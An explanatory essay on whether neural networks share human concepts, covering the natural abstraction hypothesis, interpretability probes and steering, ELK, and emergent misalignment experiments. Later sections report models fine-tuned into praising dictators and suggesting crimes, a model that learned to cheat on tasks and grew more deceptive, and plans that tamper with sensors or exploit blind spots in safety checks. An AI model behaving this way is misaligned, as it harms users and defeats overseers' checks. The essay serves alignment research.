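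Agreement on one task may also fail to carry over to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 the odd-one-out test and estimated from its choices how similarly it treated various things. These estimates explained 80% of the variation in estimates based on people's choices on the same test, and 82% of the variation in estimates based on the features people listed.

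By that measure GPT-3 had largely human concepts. But when the researchers also had it list features and rate pairs of things directly, its answers were inconsistent across tasks, unlike people's. In one comparison, similarities from one task explained less than half of the variation in those from the others. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models may well be more consistent. The result still matters for interpreting Du and colleagues' work, because a model can match people closely on one test of a concept without using the same representation in every context.

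### Why high agreement can coexist with strange errors

Average accuracy over many comparisons is a poor measure of accuracy on rare ones. Suppose 40 of the 1,854 objects are kinds of dog. Out of 4.7 million random sets of three objects, only about 44 would consist entirely of dogs. Most of the others resemble an example in the 2019 paper, an abacus, a beetle and a bison, where broad categories are enough to determine the answer. A model with no human-like idea of how one breed differs from another could therefore get all 44 wrong and lose only about a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

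These measurements also use ordinary objects, photographs and captions, so even a study with many items can't rule out disagreement over adversarial images and metamers.

A network may also contain information that it hardly uses, as AlexNet did with shape. The comparisons between pictures and captions usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which may not include the layer that determines the answer.

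Some of the failures involve something that similarity doesn't capture. A model could place Tom Cruise among actors and Mary Lee Pfeiffer among the parents of actors, as people do, and still fail to produce his name when given hers. It could place strawberries next to raspberries and miscount the r's in both words. Knowing what a thing is like is a large part of having a concept of it, but recalling a fact about it or spelling its name requires other connections, which neighbour overlap and the odd-one-out task don't measure.

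## What the failures mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis

Networks and people agree on many broad categories, perhaps only because networks learn from text and pictures that people made. The natural abstraction hypothesis offers another explanation, which is that the world itself favours certain ways of summarising it. John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, sets it out in a series of slides. It combines three claims:

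1. The world can be summarised. An astronomer predicting a planet's orbit can treat its star as a single point with a mass, because almost nothing else about the star affects the planet.
2. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.
3. Other minds, including neural networks, converge on approximately the same summaries.

Alien failures bear mainly on the third claim. If a network mistakes a cat for an elephant, we learn little about whether "cat" is a good summary of cats.

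The third claim comes in a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that there is a single set of natural abstractions, and that capable minds in the same world will arrive at it. The weak version holds only that the set of useful abstractions is small. Different minds may use different ones, but a thorough search through a network's concepts would probably turn up something close to ours. Polynesian sailors, for example, navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow, which is some evidence against the strong version but is consistent with the weak one.

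### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives an exact definition of a good summary. A latent is a variable that somebody uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. One of the paper's examples is a die of unknown bias, but a coin is simpler. Suppose half the coins in a box land heads 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. Somebody takes out one coin and flips it in two runs of 1,000 flips, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the coin's bias. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

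Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that the bias accounts for everything the runs have in common. If the first run has about 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second, but someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second run from the first. Redundancy means that either run is enough to work out the bias. This holds almost perfectly here, since a 30% coin practically never gives more than 500 heads in 1,000 flips.

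A variable can meet one condition and fail the other. The exact number of heads in the first run mediates, because it contains all the information the first run gives about the second. But it isn't redundant, because nobody can tell from the second run whether the first had 703 heads or 704. If the box instead held coins of every possible bias, we could usually tell from either run whether the coin favours heads. That fact would be redundant but wouldn't mediate, because a 60% coin and a 90% coin both favour heads and give very different runs.

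Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ mediate, so that the two runs X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can only be always equal if neither varies. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

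The result also holds approximately. In one worked example, a coin may have any bias from 0 to 1, and a person records which side came up more often in each of two runs of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second run leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result recorded for the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

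The paper applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who may think about the world in very different terms. It assumes that they give the same probability to every possible observation, divide what they observe into the same two parts, and each have a latent that accounts for everything connecting those parts. Alice can then be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "only if" holds because Bob might memorise either part and use that as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

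This theorem is about translation and doesn't guarantee that two minds share a concept. If Bob has memorised the first run, he has enough information to work out the bias, but he may never do so. Similarly, AlexNet contained information about shape but mostly classified images by texture. Wentworth and Lorell do expect minds to converge on natural latents, for reasons they offer as intuition rather than proof. A system with little room to store information should favour a natural latent because it is the smallest variable that mediates, and a system that can't rely on any single input should favour one because it is redundant.

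They also note that natural latents don't always exist. Two parts of the world have an exact natural latent only if there is something we can learn from either part alone that makes the two parts independent once we know it. The temperature of a gas comes close, since a thermometer in either half of a container gives the same reading, and two distant regions are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

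### Whether a label-trained classifier meets the assumptions

An ordinary image classifier does not meet these assumptions in any useful way. It learns the probability of a label given a picture, and makes no predictions about the pictures themselves. For example, it never predicts the right half of a photograph from the left half, so it has no prediction about how the halves are related that could match a person's.

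If we instead treat the picture as X₁ and its label as X₂, and every picture has one correct label, then the label itself is a natural latent. The picture determines the label, the label determines itself, and once we know the label, the picture adds no information about it. The theorem then guarantees only that a system which accounts for the labels has enough information to produce them. This holds whether the system uses the outline or the fur, so the theorem is compatible with a network that has a strong texture bias.

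The theorem assumes that two systems make exactly the same predictions, so it doesn't cover adversarial images, which people and the network label differently. Wentworth and Lorell allow mediation and redundancy to be approximate, but not this agreement. Requiring agreement only on average wouldn't help much, because two systems could disagree completely about one picture in a million with hardly any effect on the average.

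CLIP, the network trained on pictures with captions, comes closer to meeting the assumptions. To match pictures to captions, it has to find what the two have in common, which is roughly what a natural latent captures. If the hypothesis is right, CLIP should therefore use more human-like cues than a network trained on labels. It did so in the test with shuffled photographs, although its much larger set of training pictures could also explain that result.

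Language models also come closer to meeting the theorem's assumption that both systems make the same predictions, because they predict text. The reversal curse, however, is a disagreement about predictions. When a person learns a fact in one order, their predictions also change for the reverse order, but GPT-3's did not. The theorem doesn't cover two systems that differ in this way, so alien failures can't refute it, but they do show that its main assumption often fails for real networks.

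### Olah's curve

Chris Olah's curve is a guess about when that assumption might hold. It has a valley where models have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. The curve then rises to crisp concepts near human ability and falls as concepts become increasingly alien. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) summarizes his wider views, and he endorsed it in the comments as "pretty accurate".

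Someone there asked Olah where on the curve he would put AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. He called his answer "wild speculation", but thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. In his view, concepts at the far end of the curve are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them, but increasingly hard to learn. They are alien in the way quantum mechanics would have been to a physicist in 1800.

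Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, found the evidence for the crisp part of the curve weak. The evidence was that better image classifiers seemed to have more human-like concepts. But researchers often couldn't say how a network built those concepts, and the images that most strongly activated a given neuron could be unrecognizable. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but still hard to find. Neuroscientists, for example, can't identify human concepts from the wiring of a brain.

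Sparse autoencoders, a newer tool, have not settled whether the hypothesis is true. They break a network's activity into a large number of features, many of which look like human concepts. Some readers discussing Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) took this as strong support for the hypothesis. Leo Gao, who led the work applying the method to GPT-4, replied that it was weak evidence in either direction. Most features had no simple description that predicted exactly when they would be active. When GPT-4's activity was replaced with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model performed only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

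### Whether the failures fade

The 2021 LessWrong essay that drew on Olah's curve uses the curve to defend the hypothesis against alien failures. It places texture bias in the curve's valley, arguing that a classifier misses much of what makes shape useful because it gets flat snapshots, while people see a moving, three-dimensional world. The essay therefore predicts that networks trained on video will rely more on shape. It places adversarial images in the valley too, but attributes them to the data rather than the network. The training photographs allow a network to draw the boundary between two categories very close to ordinary examples, so a tiny change can push an image across it.

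If networks lack capacity, larger ones should do better. If the problem is the photographs, more of the same kind may not help, as the essay acknowledges. Either way, the essay treats the failures as signs of immaturity that should fade as networks improve.

| Failure | What happened in better systems | What seems to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Texture bias | Shape bias rose from 22% in ResNet-50 to 87% in ViT-22B, compared with 96% for people | Different training, perhaps size |
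| Adversarial images | High accuracy did not remove them | Training on altered images |
| Metamers | Networks trained on larger sets of images did no better | Training on altered images, but only partly |
| Reversal curse | Every size of GPT-3 failed, while GPT-5 does well on facts from the web | Practice in both directions, time to reason |
| Letter counting | Recent commercial models are nearly always right when they reason | Spelling the word out first |

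The 87% figure comes from a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay about adversarial images. The commenter suspects that developers deliberately trained the texture bias away, and that size alone did not remove it. Earlier experiments make this plausible. ResNet-50 came to rely more on shape than texture after training on stylised pictures, so it already had the capacity. DINOv2 did so without labels or video, so video isn't necessary either. Texture bias has faded much as the curve predicts, but apparently not because earlier networks lacked capacity. ViT-22B's errors also still matched people's errors less well than people's errors match each other.

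The reversal curse and the counting errors have become less common in a different way. GPT-5 may have learned each direction of a fact separately, and spelling a word out lets models work around tokenization. Better answers here don't show that the underlying representations have become more human.

### Whether more training can remove the squiggles

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether networks could be trained to resist adversarial images. Yudkowsky expected networks to learn categories with "weird squiggles" in their boundaries, meaning strange inputs that look like normal members of a category to the network but not to us. He did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly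 takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

The essay describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how squiggles can remain in a network with near-perfect accuracy. Their data came from two spheres with the same centre in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet most of the axes of its boundary were wrong, and it would have misclassified some points on the spheres. Distance from the centre is about as natural a summary of this data as possible, but the network got nearly everything right without learning it properly.

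A later experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo supports Christiano's view. They trained networks to resist small changes to photographs, then found larger changes that still altered the networks' answers. These changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that fooled the networks also altered what people said they saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people.

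The essay concludes that removing the squiggles may be feasible. One commenter replies that adversarial training treats the symptom, because somebody has to decide in advance which changes an attacker can make. The metamer results support this reply, since people could barely recognise some images that adversarially trained networks still treated as equivalent. A network's categories can therefore become more human for images close to ordinary photographs and remain strange for other images.

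### A superhuman player with a simple blind spot

Go offers a harder test, because the best programs have long played far better than humans. Players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The second program found a strategy that won almost every game. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then encircles the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo doesn't react until the ring can't be saved. Good amateurs learned the strategy and beat top programs without a computer's help.

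Defenders tried adding such positions to KataGo's training, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Newly trained attackers still beat each version in most games.

KataGo's failure doesn't fit the curve well. The curve places KataGo beyond human ability, where concepts should be alien because they are too advanced for us. But noticing when stones are surrounded is a skill beginners learn, and KataGo seems to have a version of it that works for nearly every shape in normal play and fails for large rings. A curve with a single measure of strength can't show that KataGo is superhuman on average but weak in one place.

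In his review of Olah's views, Filan writes that human players have learned a lot from Go programs by studying their moves, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that anybody had gained from looking inside them. Nor did he know of anyone who had checked whether the programs understand the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have fully worked out. People had learned little from the programs' playing strength about which concepts the programs used.

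A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that KataGo is a narrow system that mostly played against itself, and that rings of this kind hardly ever arose in those games. But this explanation also implies that a system can become superhuman at a task without learning some of the simple concepts that people use for it.

### Whether any failure could count against the hypothesis

Several of these failures have reasonable excuses. The classifier was trained only on snapshots, the language model never received letters as input, and KataGo rarely encountered a ring of stones in training. But if every such excuse is allowed, the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts nothing. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this objection.

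Besides the two cameras, the essay describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white squares. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. With plenty of memory, it could learn a separate rule for each square and need no abstractions. If its training favours short programs, it will probably learn "top half" and "bottom half". Another program scores points for a white rim around a black centre, so it learns "rim" and "centre" instead, even though it sees the same grid in the same way. Defenders would have to limit the hypothesis to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals to exclude such cases. This is close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts, which the essay calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".

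A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that, of these conditions, only a mostly shared environment is fully necessary. Different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it, the commenter argues. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but came to need both concepts as their abilities grew. Different goals and constraints shouldn't matter either, as long as they reward general-purpose abilities and the system acquires those abilities. If such systems failed to converge, the commenter says, that would be some of the clearest evidence against the hypothesis and would falsify it.

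The reply also argues that systems should converge on natural abstractions because reasoning can't be both efficient and correct without them. A system could instead simulate everything in full detail, but this might take exponentially more computing power or data. If it used abstractions that don't fit the world, its predictions would be wrong. The reply adds that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so weaker systems may use different members of the set, but we shouldn't find a continuous range of concepts among them. Another commenter adds that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves.

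This makes the hypothesis testable, but only on systems with general-purpose abilities, which excludes most of the networks that produced the alien failures. The argument that flawed concepts hurt performance also has a gap. Training rewards a network for being right on average over the cases it meets, so a concept that fails only in rare cases barely hurts performance until somebody looks for those cases. KataGo's concept of a surrounded group took little computation and was almost always correct, so ordinary play did little to improve it. The same was true of the network that separated the spheres.

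The claim that natural abstractions are discrete is easier to test on existing networks, and the texture experiments are relevant but don't settle it. Shape bias rose in small steps as Hermann and colleagues changed the training photographs. Because shape bias is an average over many images, this gradual rise could mean either that there is a continuous range of concepts between texture and shape, or that the network switched from a texture concept to a shape concept in one category after another. To tell these apart, researchers would need to follow individual categories as the training changes.

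### Electrons and values

In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he expects an AI's concepts about predicting the natural world to line up noticeably with ours, and writes that "it wouldn't surprise me to find distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expects less agreement on concepts of possible actions, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. People often sum up his position with the passage from *AGI Ruin* that calls an AI's thoughts utterly alien, but the comment gives a more graded view.

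One of Yudkowsky's examples is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't in the environment, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. It might instead have several categories for how well different methods work on a problem. A child who can spell finds it easy to count the r's in "strawberry" and hard to write a fluent essay. For many language models it was the other way round, so a model that sorted tasks by what is easy for itself would sort them very differently from us. Yudkowsky concedes that an AI might still have a concept that matches the human one.

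He puts human values among the heavily reflective concepts. One commenter accepts that values depend on what goes on inside people, but points out that an AI also has to predict people. Treating people as pursuing certain goals is an efficient way to do that, so the AI should end up with a fairly explicit representation of what they value. Another commenter objects that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. An AI that predicts people well would need both concepts, and it isn't clear which one we would want it to use.

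A later reply argues that an AI could have a human concept for one purpose but not for another. It may well learn "easy for a human to understand" as a fact about humans, but we shouldn't expect it to think about its own work in those terms.

Wentworth considers natural abstraction his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at 10% to 20%. The alien failures do little to settle this, because they involve cats, family relations and the letters of words. These are mostly concepts about the outside world, where Yudkowsky most expects networks to agree with humans. If networks had thoroughly alien concepts even there, both men would have been wrong, but the failures show a milder difference. Experiments of this kind on reflective or value-laden concepts are scarce.

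Another commenter doubts the hypothesis for the opposite reason. Predictions made with human concepts have some error, and the commenter expects a powerful AI to aim for much less. On this view, any set of concepts that achieves this will be very different from ours, although the AI could still model how people think. This view concerns the far end of Olah's curve, and failures in today's systems can neither support it nor rule it out.

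### What would count against each version

The claim that the world can be summarised would be doubtful if natural latents rarely existed in real data. Researchers could test this by taking two distant parts of a scene, or two well-separated times in a video, and looking for a short summary that can be worked out from either part alone and that makes the two parts nearly independent once it is known. If they repeatedly found no such summary in ordinary environments, the rest of the hypothesis would have little support. Wentworth thinks this is unlikely because science depends on such summaries.

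Human concepts would not be the natural ones if researchers found good summaries of this kind that grouped things differently than our categories do. Researchers could test this with many separate glimpses of the same animal. If "dog" is natural, a few glimpses should be enough to show that the animal is a dog, and knowing that it is a dog should account for much of what the glimpses have in common.

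Two general-purpose systems could refute the strong version of convergence if they learned from the same environment, predicted it equally well, and still used different concepts. Unusual concepts in a narrow classifier don't meet this standard, and neither do conceptual differences between systems whose predictions disagree. If individual categories shifted gradually as goals changed, that would count against the claim that abstractions are discrete.

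All of that would be compatible with the weak version of the hypothesis. The weak version would be wrong if a thorough search of many capable networks found no usable counterpart for ordinary human concepts, or only counterparts too complicated for anyone to specify. For common objects, the evidence so far supports the weak version, since language models sorted 1,854 of them much as people do.

Olah's curve predicts that confused concepts become rare as systems approach human ability. KataGo is already evidence against this rule for single tasks. More failures of this kind in general-purpose systems, on ideas that beginners grasp, would be evidence against it more broadly.

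Yudkowsky's view would lose support if researchers found a representation of human values that appeared in separately trained systems, matched people's judgements in unfamiliar cases, and guided the systems' choices. A system's ability to describe human values would not be enough, because he already expects a capable AI to predict what people say.

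## What divergent concepts would mean for concept-based alignment

Even if researchers found a representation of human values inside a network, they would still have to make the system act on it. Several methods aim to do this, or something less ambitious such as watching for signs of deception. They differ in how closely the network's concepts must match ours.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what would happen if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's own. The AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what our words mean to us. People looking inside it would find only rough correlates of human concepts, which would fail in new situations. Even an AI whose goal was to keep humans around might replace us with something that fitted its own idea of a human. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable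 in that world. He calls this picture oversimplified and says the more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is so long that people would have to specify it very precisely.

The alien failures suggest a smaller gap than this, so it matters how large a gap each method can tolerate.

### Reading and shifting a concept

Probes and steering both treat a concept as a direction in a network's activity. Let h be the list of numbers at one layer, and let v be a list of the same length that gives the direction for a concept such as deception. The simplest probe calculates v · h and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Steering changes the activity itself, replacing h with

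h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α adds more of the concept, and a negative one takes some away.

The essay *Is Interpretability All We Need?* imagines a warning light for "supervillainy" in a language model. If the user wants a script for a superhero comic, we can ignore the light when the villain speaks. If it comes on while the model is helping to plan a UN disarmament conference, we throw the text away and start again. The light has to catch nearly every real case, but it can raise a fair number of false alarms. An odd cue that sets it off too often would do little damage, but a blind spot like KataGo's could make it useless.

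Steering works only if the direction affects what the system does. AlexNet hardly uses its information about shape, so adding more of a shape direction might change nothing.

### Giving a system human values as its goal

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether ordinary training could produce an AI that pursues human values. The AI would first learn to predict the world, including people, and so form a compact representation of what people value. Developers would then train it on data about what people want. These data would reflect human values imperfectly, but the AI might fit them most easily by using the representation it already has. This works only if the data are good enough to favour that representation but too noisy for the AI to do even better by learning how people produced them, mistakes included. Wentworth says that data meeting both conditions may not exist.

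His estimates concern several different things:

- **The inputs to human values.** These are the things people care about, such as liberty, and people can share the concept of liberty while disagreeing about how much it matters. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later explained that the 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis being true and these inputs being natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85%.
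- **The values themselves.** He considers it more uncertain whether these are a natural abstraction, partly because they vary so much between cultures.
- **Using the representation.** If the AI has a simple representation of human values, he gives a 10% to 20% chance that training leads it to pursue them.
- **The whole path.** He puts this at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

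Multiplying the original 70% by 10% to 20% gives 7% to 14%, which fits Wentworth's overall figure. On these numbers, the AI most likely has the right concept but doesn't act on it. One reader pointed out that a capable AI would also have concepts of what various groups say about human values, and that one of these would probably fit the developers' data better than the values themselves. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

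*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), also by Wentworth, proposes setting the AI's goal directly. It assumes that the AI has an internal concept of a suitable goal and a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any goal it is given. Researchers would locate both and connect them. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search", and guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in the AI's terms than "human values".

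Wentworth doesn't think retargeting is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a goal that is only nearly right could be fatal. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that even if an AI has concepts corresponding to what we care about, they could be very fuzzy.

In his comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky also doubts that current methods can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI has a concept that closely matches the one they want. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve this either, and gave retargeting as an example of what he hopes for instead.

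### Picking the best of a million plans

An AI that searches for the best plan can turn a small difference in concepts into a large mistake. Suppose it has a million plans for raising a company's profits and uses a network to reject the unacceptable ones. Suppose also that the network's concept of "acceptable" matches ours on 99.9% of the plans, and that the network accepts the other 1,000, which people would reject.

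The AI picks the plan with the highest expected profit among those the network accepts. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans that the network accepts but people would reject have higher expected profits than every plan that both accept. The AI will then always choose a plan that people would reject, even though a random pick would be one of the 1,000 only once in a thousand tries. Correcting the other 990 errors would raise agreement to 99.999% but wouldn't change the AI's choice.

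The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the most profitable plans being among those wrongly accepted. This seems plausible when breaking a rule is profitable, as fraud sometimes is. It is also plausible if the score comes from the network's own concept, as it would after retargeting, because the search would then favour whatever the network most overrates. Deliberate searches for such errors produced adversarial images and the attack that beat KataGo.

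One reply is that real systems can't search so widely. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* thinks an AI might consider ten plans, or perhaps a million, out of a vastly larger number of possible ones. If it draws n plans at random from our million, the chance that it comes across at least one of the ten bad ones is

1 − (1 − n/1,000,000)¹⁰

This is about 0.01% for ten plans, 1% for a thousand and 65% for a hundred thousand. However, the commenter's main point is that the outcome depends mostly on which plans the AI generates. A system that has learned to suggest profitable plans would find the ten far more often than chance. A narrow search is safer if the suggestions resemble what a person might propose.

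Whether retargeting would work also depends on how an AI generates plans. Another commenter notes that a chess program relies on shortcuts for judging which moves lead to a win, and these would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth had argued earlier in the discussion that a general-purpose search can create shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination. If he is wrong, a retargeted AI would pursue its new goal poorly, which would make the AI less useful but an error in the goal less dangerous.

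Another defence is to use several checks. If a second check catches each of the ten bad plans 99% of the time, independently, the chance that any gets through is about 10%. With a third check, it is about 0.1%. But a wider search weakens this protection. A billion plans with the same proportions would include 10,000 such bad plans, and on average one would pass both extra checks. The checks may also not be independent. Separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered image, so a second network with similar training could share the first one's mistakes.

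Finally, a person could review the winning plan. That takes much less work than reviewing a million plans, and it would probably stop a crude fraud. But it doesn't help if the plan looks good to the reviewer for the same reason it looked good to the network.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider the case where human review fails. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

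More cameras and more attentive reviewers would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might still get past them and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

To predict the video correctly, the AI must have taken the tampering into account. The problem is getting it to report the tampering. The obvious approach is to add a part called a reporter, train it to answer questions in simple cases where people are sure of the truth, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator puts the AI's own picture of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when the video misleads people, which is when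 people need a truthful answer.

Whether the honest reporter or the human simulator is simpler depends on how far the AI's concepts are from ours. People think of the diamond as being in the vault or in the robber's bag. If the AI instead kept track of what is at each point in space, the honest reporter could translate by checking each point in turn. If the AI represented the world as atoms, or in a way that matched no human abstraction, the translation would get longer, with no obvious limit. The human simulator would stay the same size because it depends only on how people think. Training that favours simple solutions would therefore tend to find the honest reporter when the concepts are close and the human simulator when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences, where the AI's way of thinking contains nothing we would recognise as an abstraction.

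They also considered penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. This might favour the translator, which can reuse work the AI has already done, but they found possible cases where the penalty fails. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC says it could find such a case for every training strategy it had thought of, though these cases may never come up in practice. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to distinguishing a diamond that is really there from one that only appears on camera.

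### Emergent misalignment and the concept of bad behaviour

A system can't pursue or monitor human values unless its moral concepts are good enough to use. Some of the best evidence on this comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

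Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. Asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activity before and after training. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The top one responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

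Nadaf looked for something similar in a model with 14 billion parameters before any bad training. He gave it the same text twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in similar directions, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale where random directions would score 0.0008 and identical ones 1. Bad training normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but no answers were misaligned when Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout training. Adding them to the model without bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

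These results suggest that models have a general concept of bad behaviour. GPT-4o linked insecure code with robbing banks and praising dictators without being taught the link, and people would call all three bad. The control with the security course suggests that the concept depends on intentions, as human moral concepts do. If one direction controls so much behaviour, developers could monitor or suppress it. Only 35 further training steps on correct health advice were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.5%.

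The same results could also be signs of an alien concept. A human programmer who picks up careless habits doesn't start to admire dictators. People distinguish a careless doctor from a malicious one, but adding Nadaf's directions, which came from contrasting reckless speakers with careful ones, produced broad misalignment. Several of the other features that Wang and colleagues found concerned sarcasm and fiction, so the model may have a concept of how villains talk more than a concept of harm.

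A model's categories may also depend on what it has read. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment went away when the researchers used documents, written like ordinary training text, to break the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour. So the facts about cheating didn't determine the link. This makes it harder to treat the model's category as reflecting a natural division in the world, although a person's moral views can also change with reading.

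A different explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and one of their results fits it. They trained models on user-rated chemistry answers from a website, and even the best-rated answers caused some misalignment, though the worst-rated ones caused more. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

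Nadaf's evidence has weaknesses too. It comes from one model, and the intervention that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being trained on. That could explain why nothing spread to other subjects, although removing random directions had no such effect. In his training runs, insecure code caused no more misalignment than the security-course version. The model's answers therefore didn't show the difference that defines the phenomenon, though a subtler measure of the first training step did detect a difference between the two versions.

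Together, the experiments suggest that models have broad internal categories that overlap with the human idea of bad behaviour, and that changing those categories changes what models do. They provide much less evidence about whether a model would judge a difficult case the way people do.

### How reliable the directions are

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested steering on four openly available models. They compared each model after good and bad training, read descriptions of the features that had changed most, and chose about 30 per model that seemed related to misalignment. Only 20% of these caused misalignment when the researchers added them. How much a feature had changed in training didn't predict whether steering with it would work.

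The descriptions still helped. Across three of the models, the chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6% at their best usable strength, compared with at most 0.2% for features picked at random from those that had changed most. The strongest feature, in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, produced a rate of 62%, above the 35% caused by the bad training. It responded to attempts to make a chatbot play an "evil" or "uncensored" character.

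Steering with a feature that could cause misalignment did not always repair a misaligned model. One feature in Gemma 2 cut misalignment to about 1% in models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. But the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair the misaligned models across those subjects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that steering repairs a model best when the feature matches the way that model went wrong. A developer who found and suppressed one "misalignment" direction could therefore miss others.

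In a related result, Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing his directions from the model's activity during training, but failed in three attempts to remove it by editing the weights of a finished model. In the clearest case, almost all of the structure re-formed inside the space he had cleared.

Reading a feature has worked better than steering in some tests. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The model's answers became misaligned only when the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject, but the toxic persona feature's activation rose noticeably at 5%. Although the feature was chosen to detect a different kind of bad behaviour, it was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive according to other tests.

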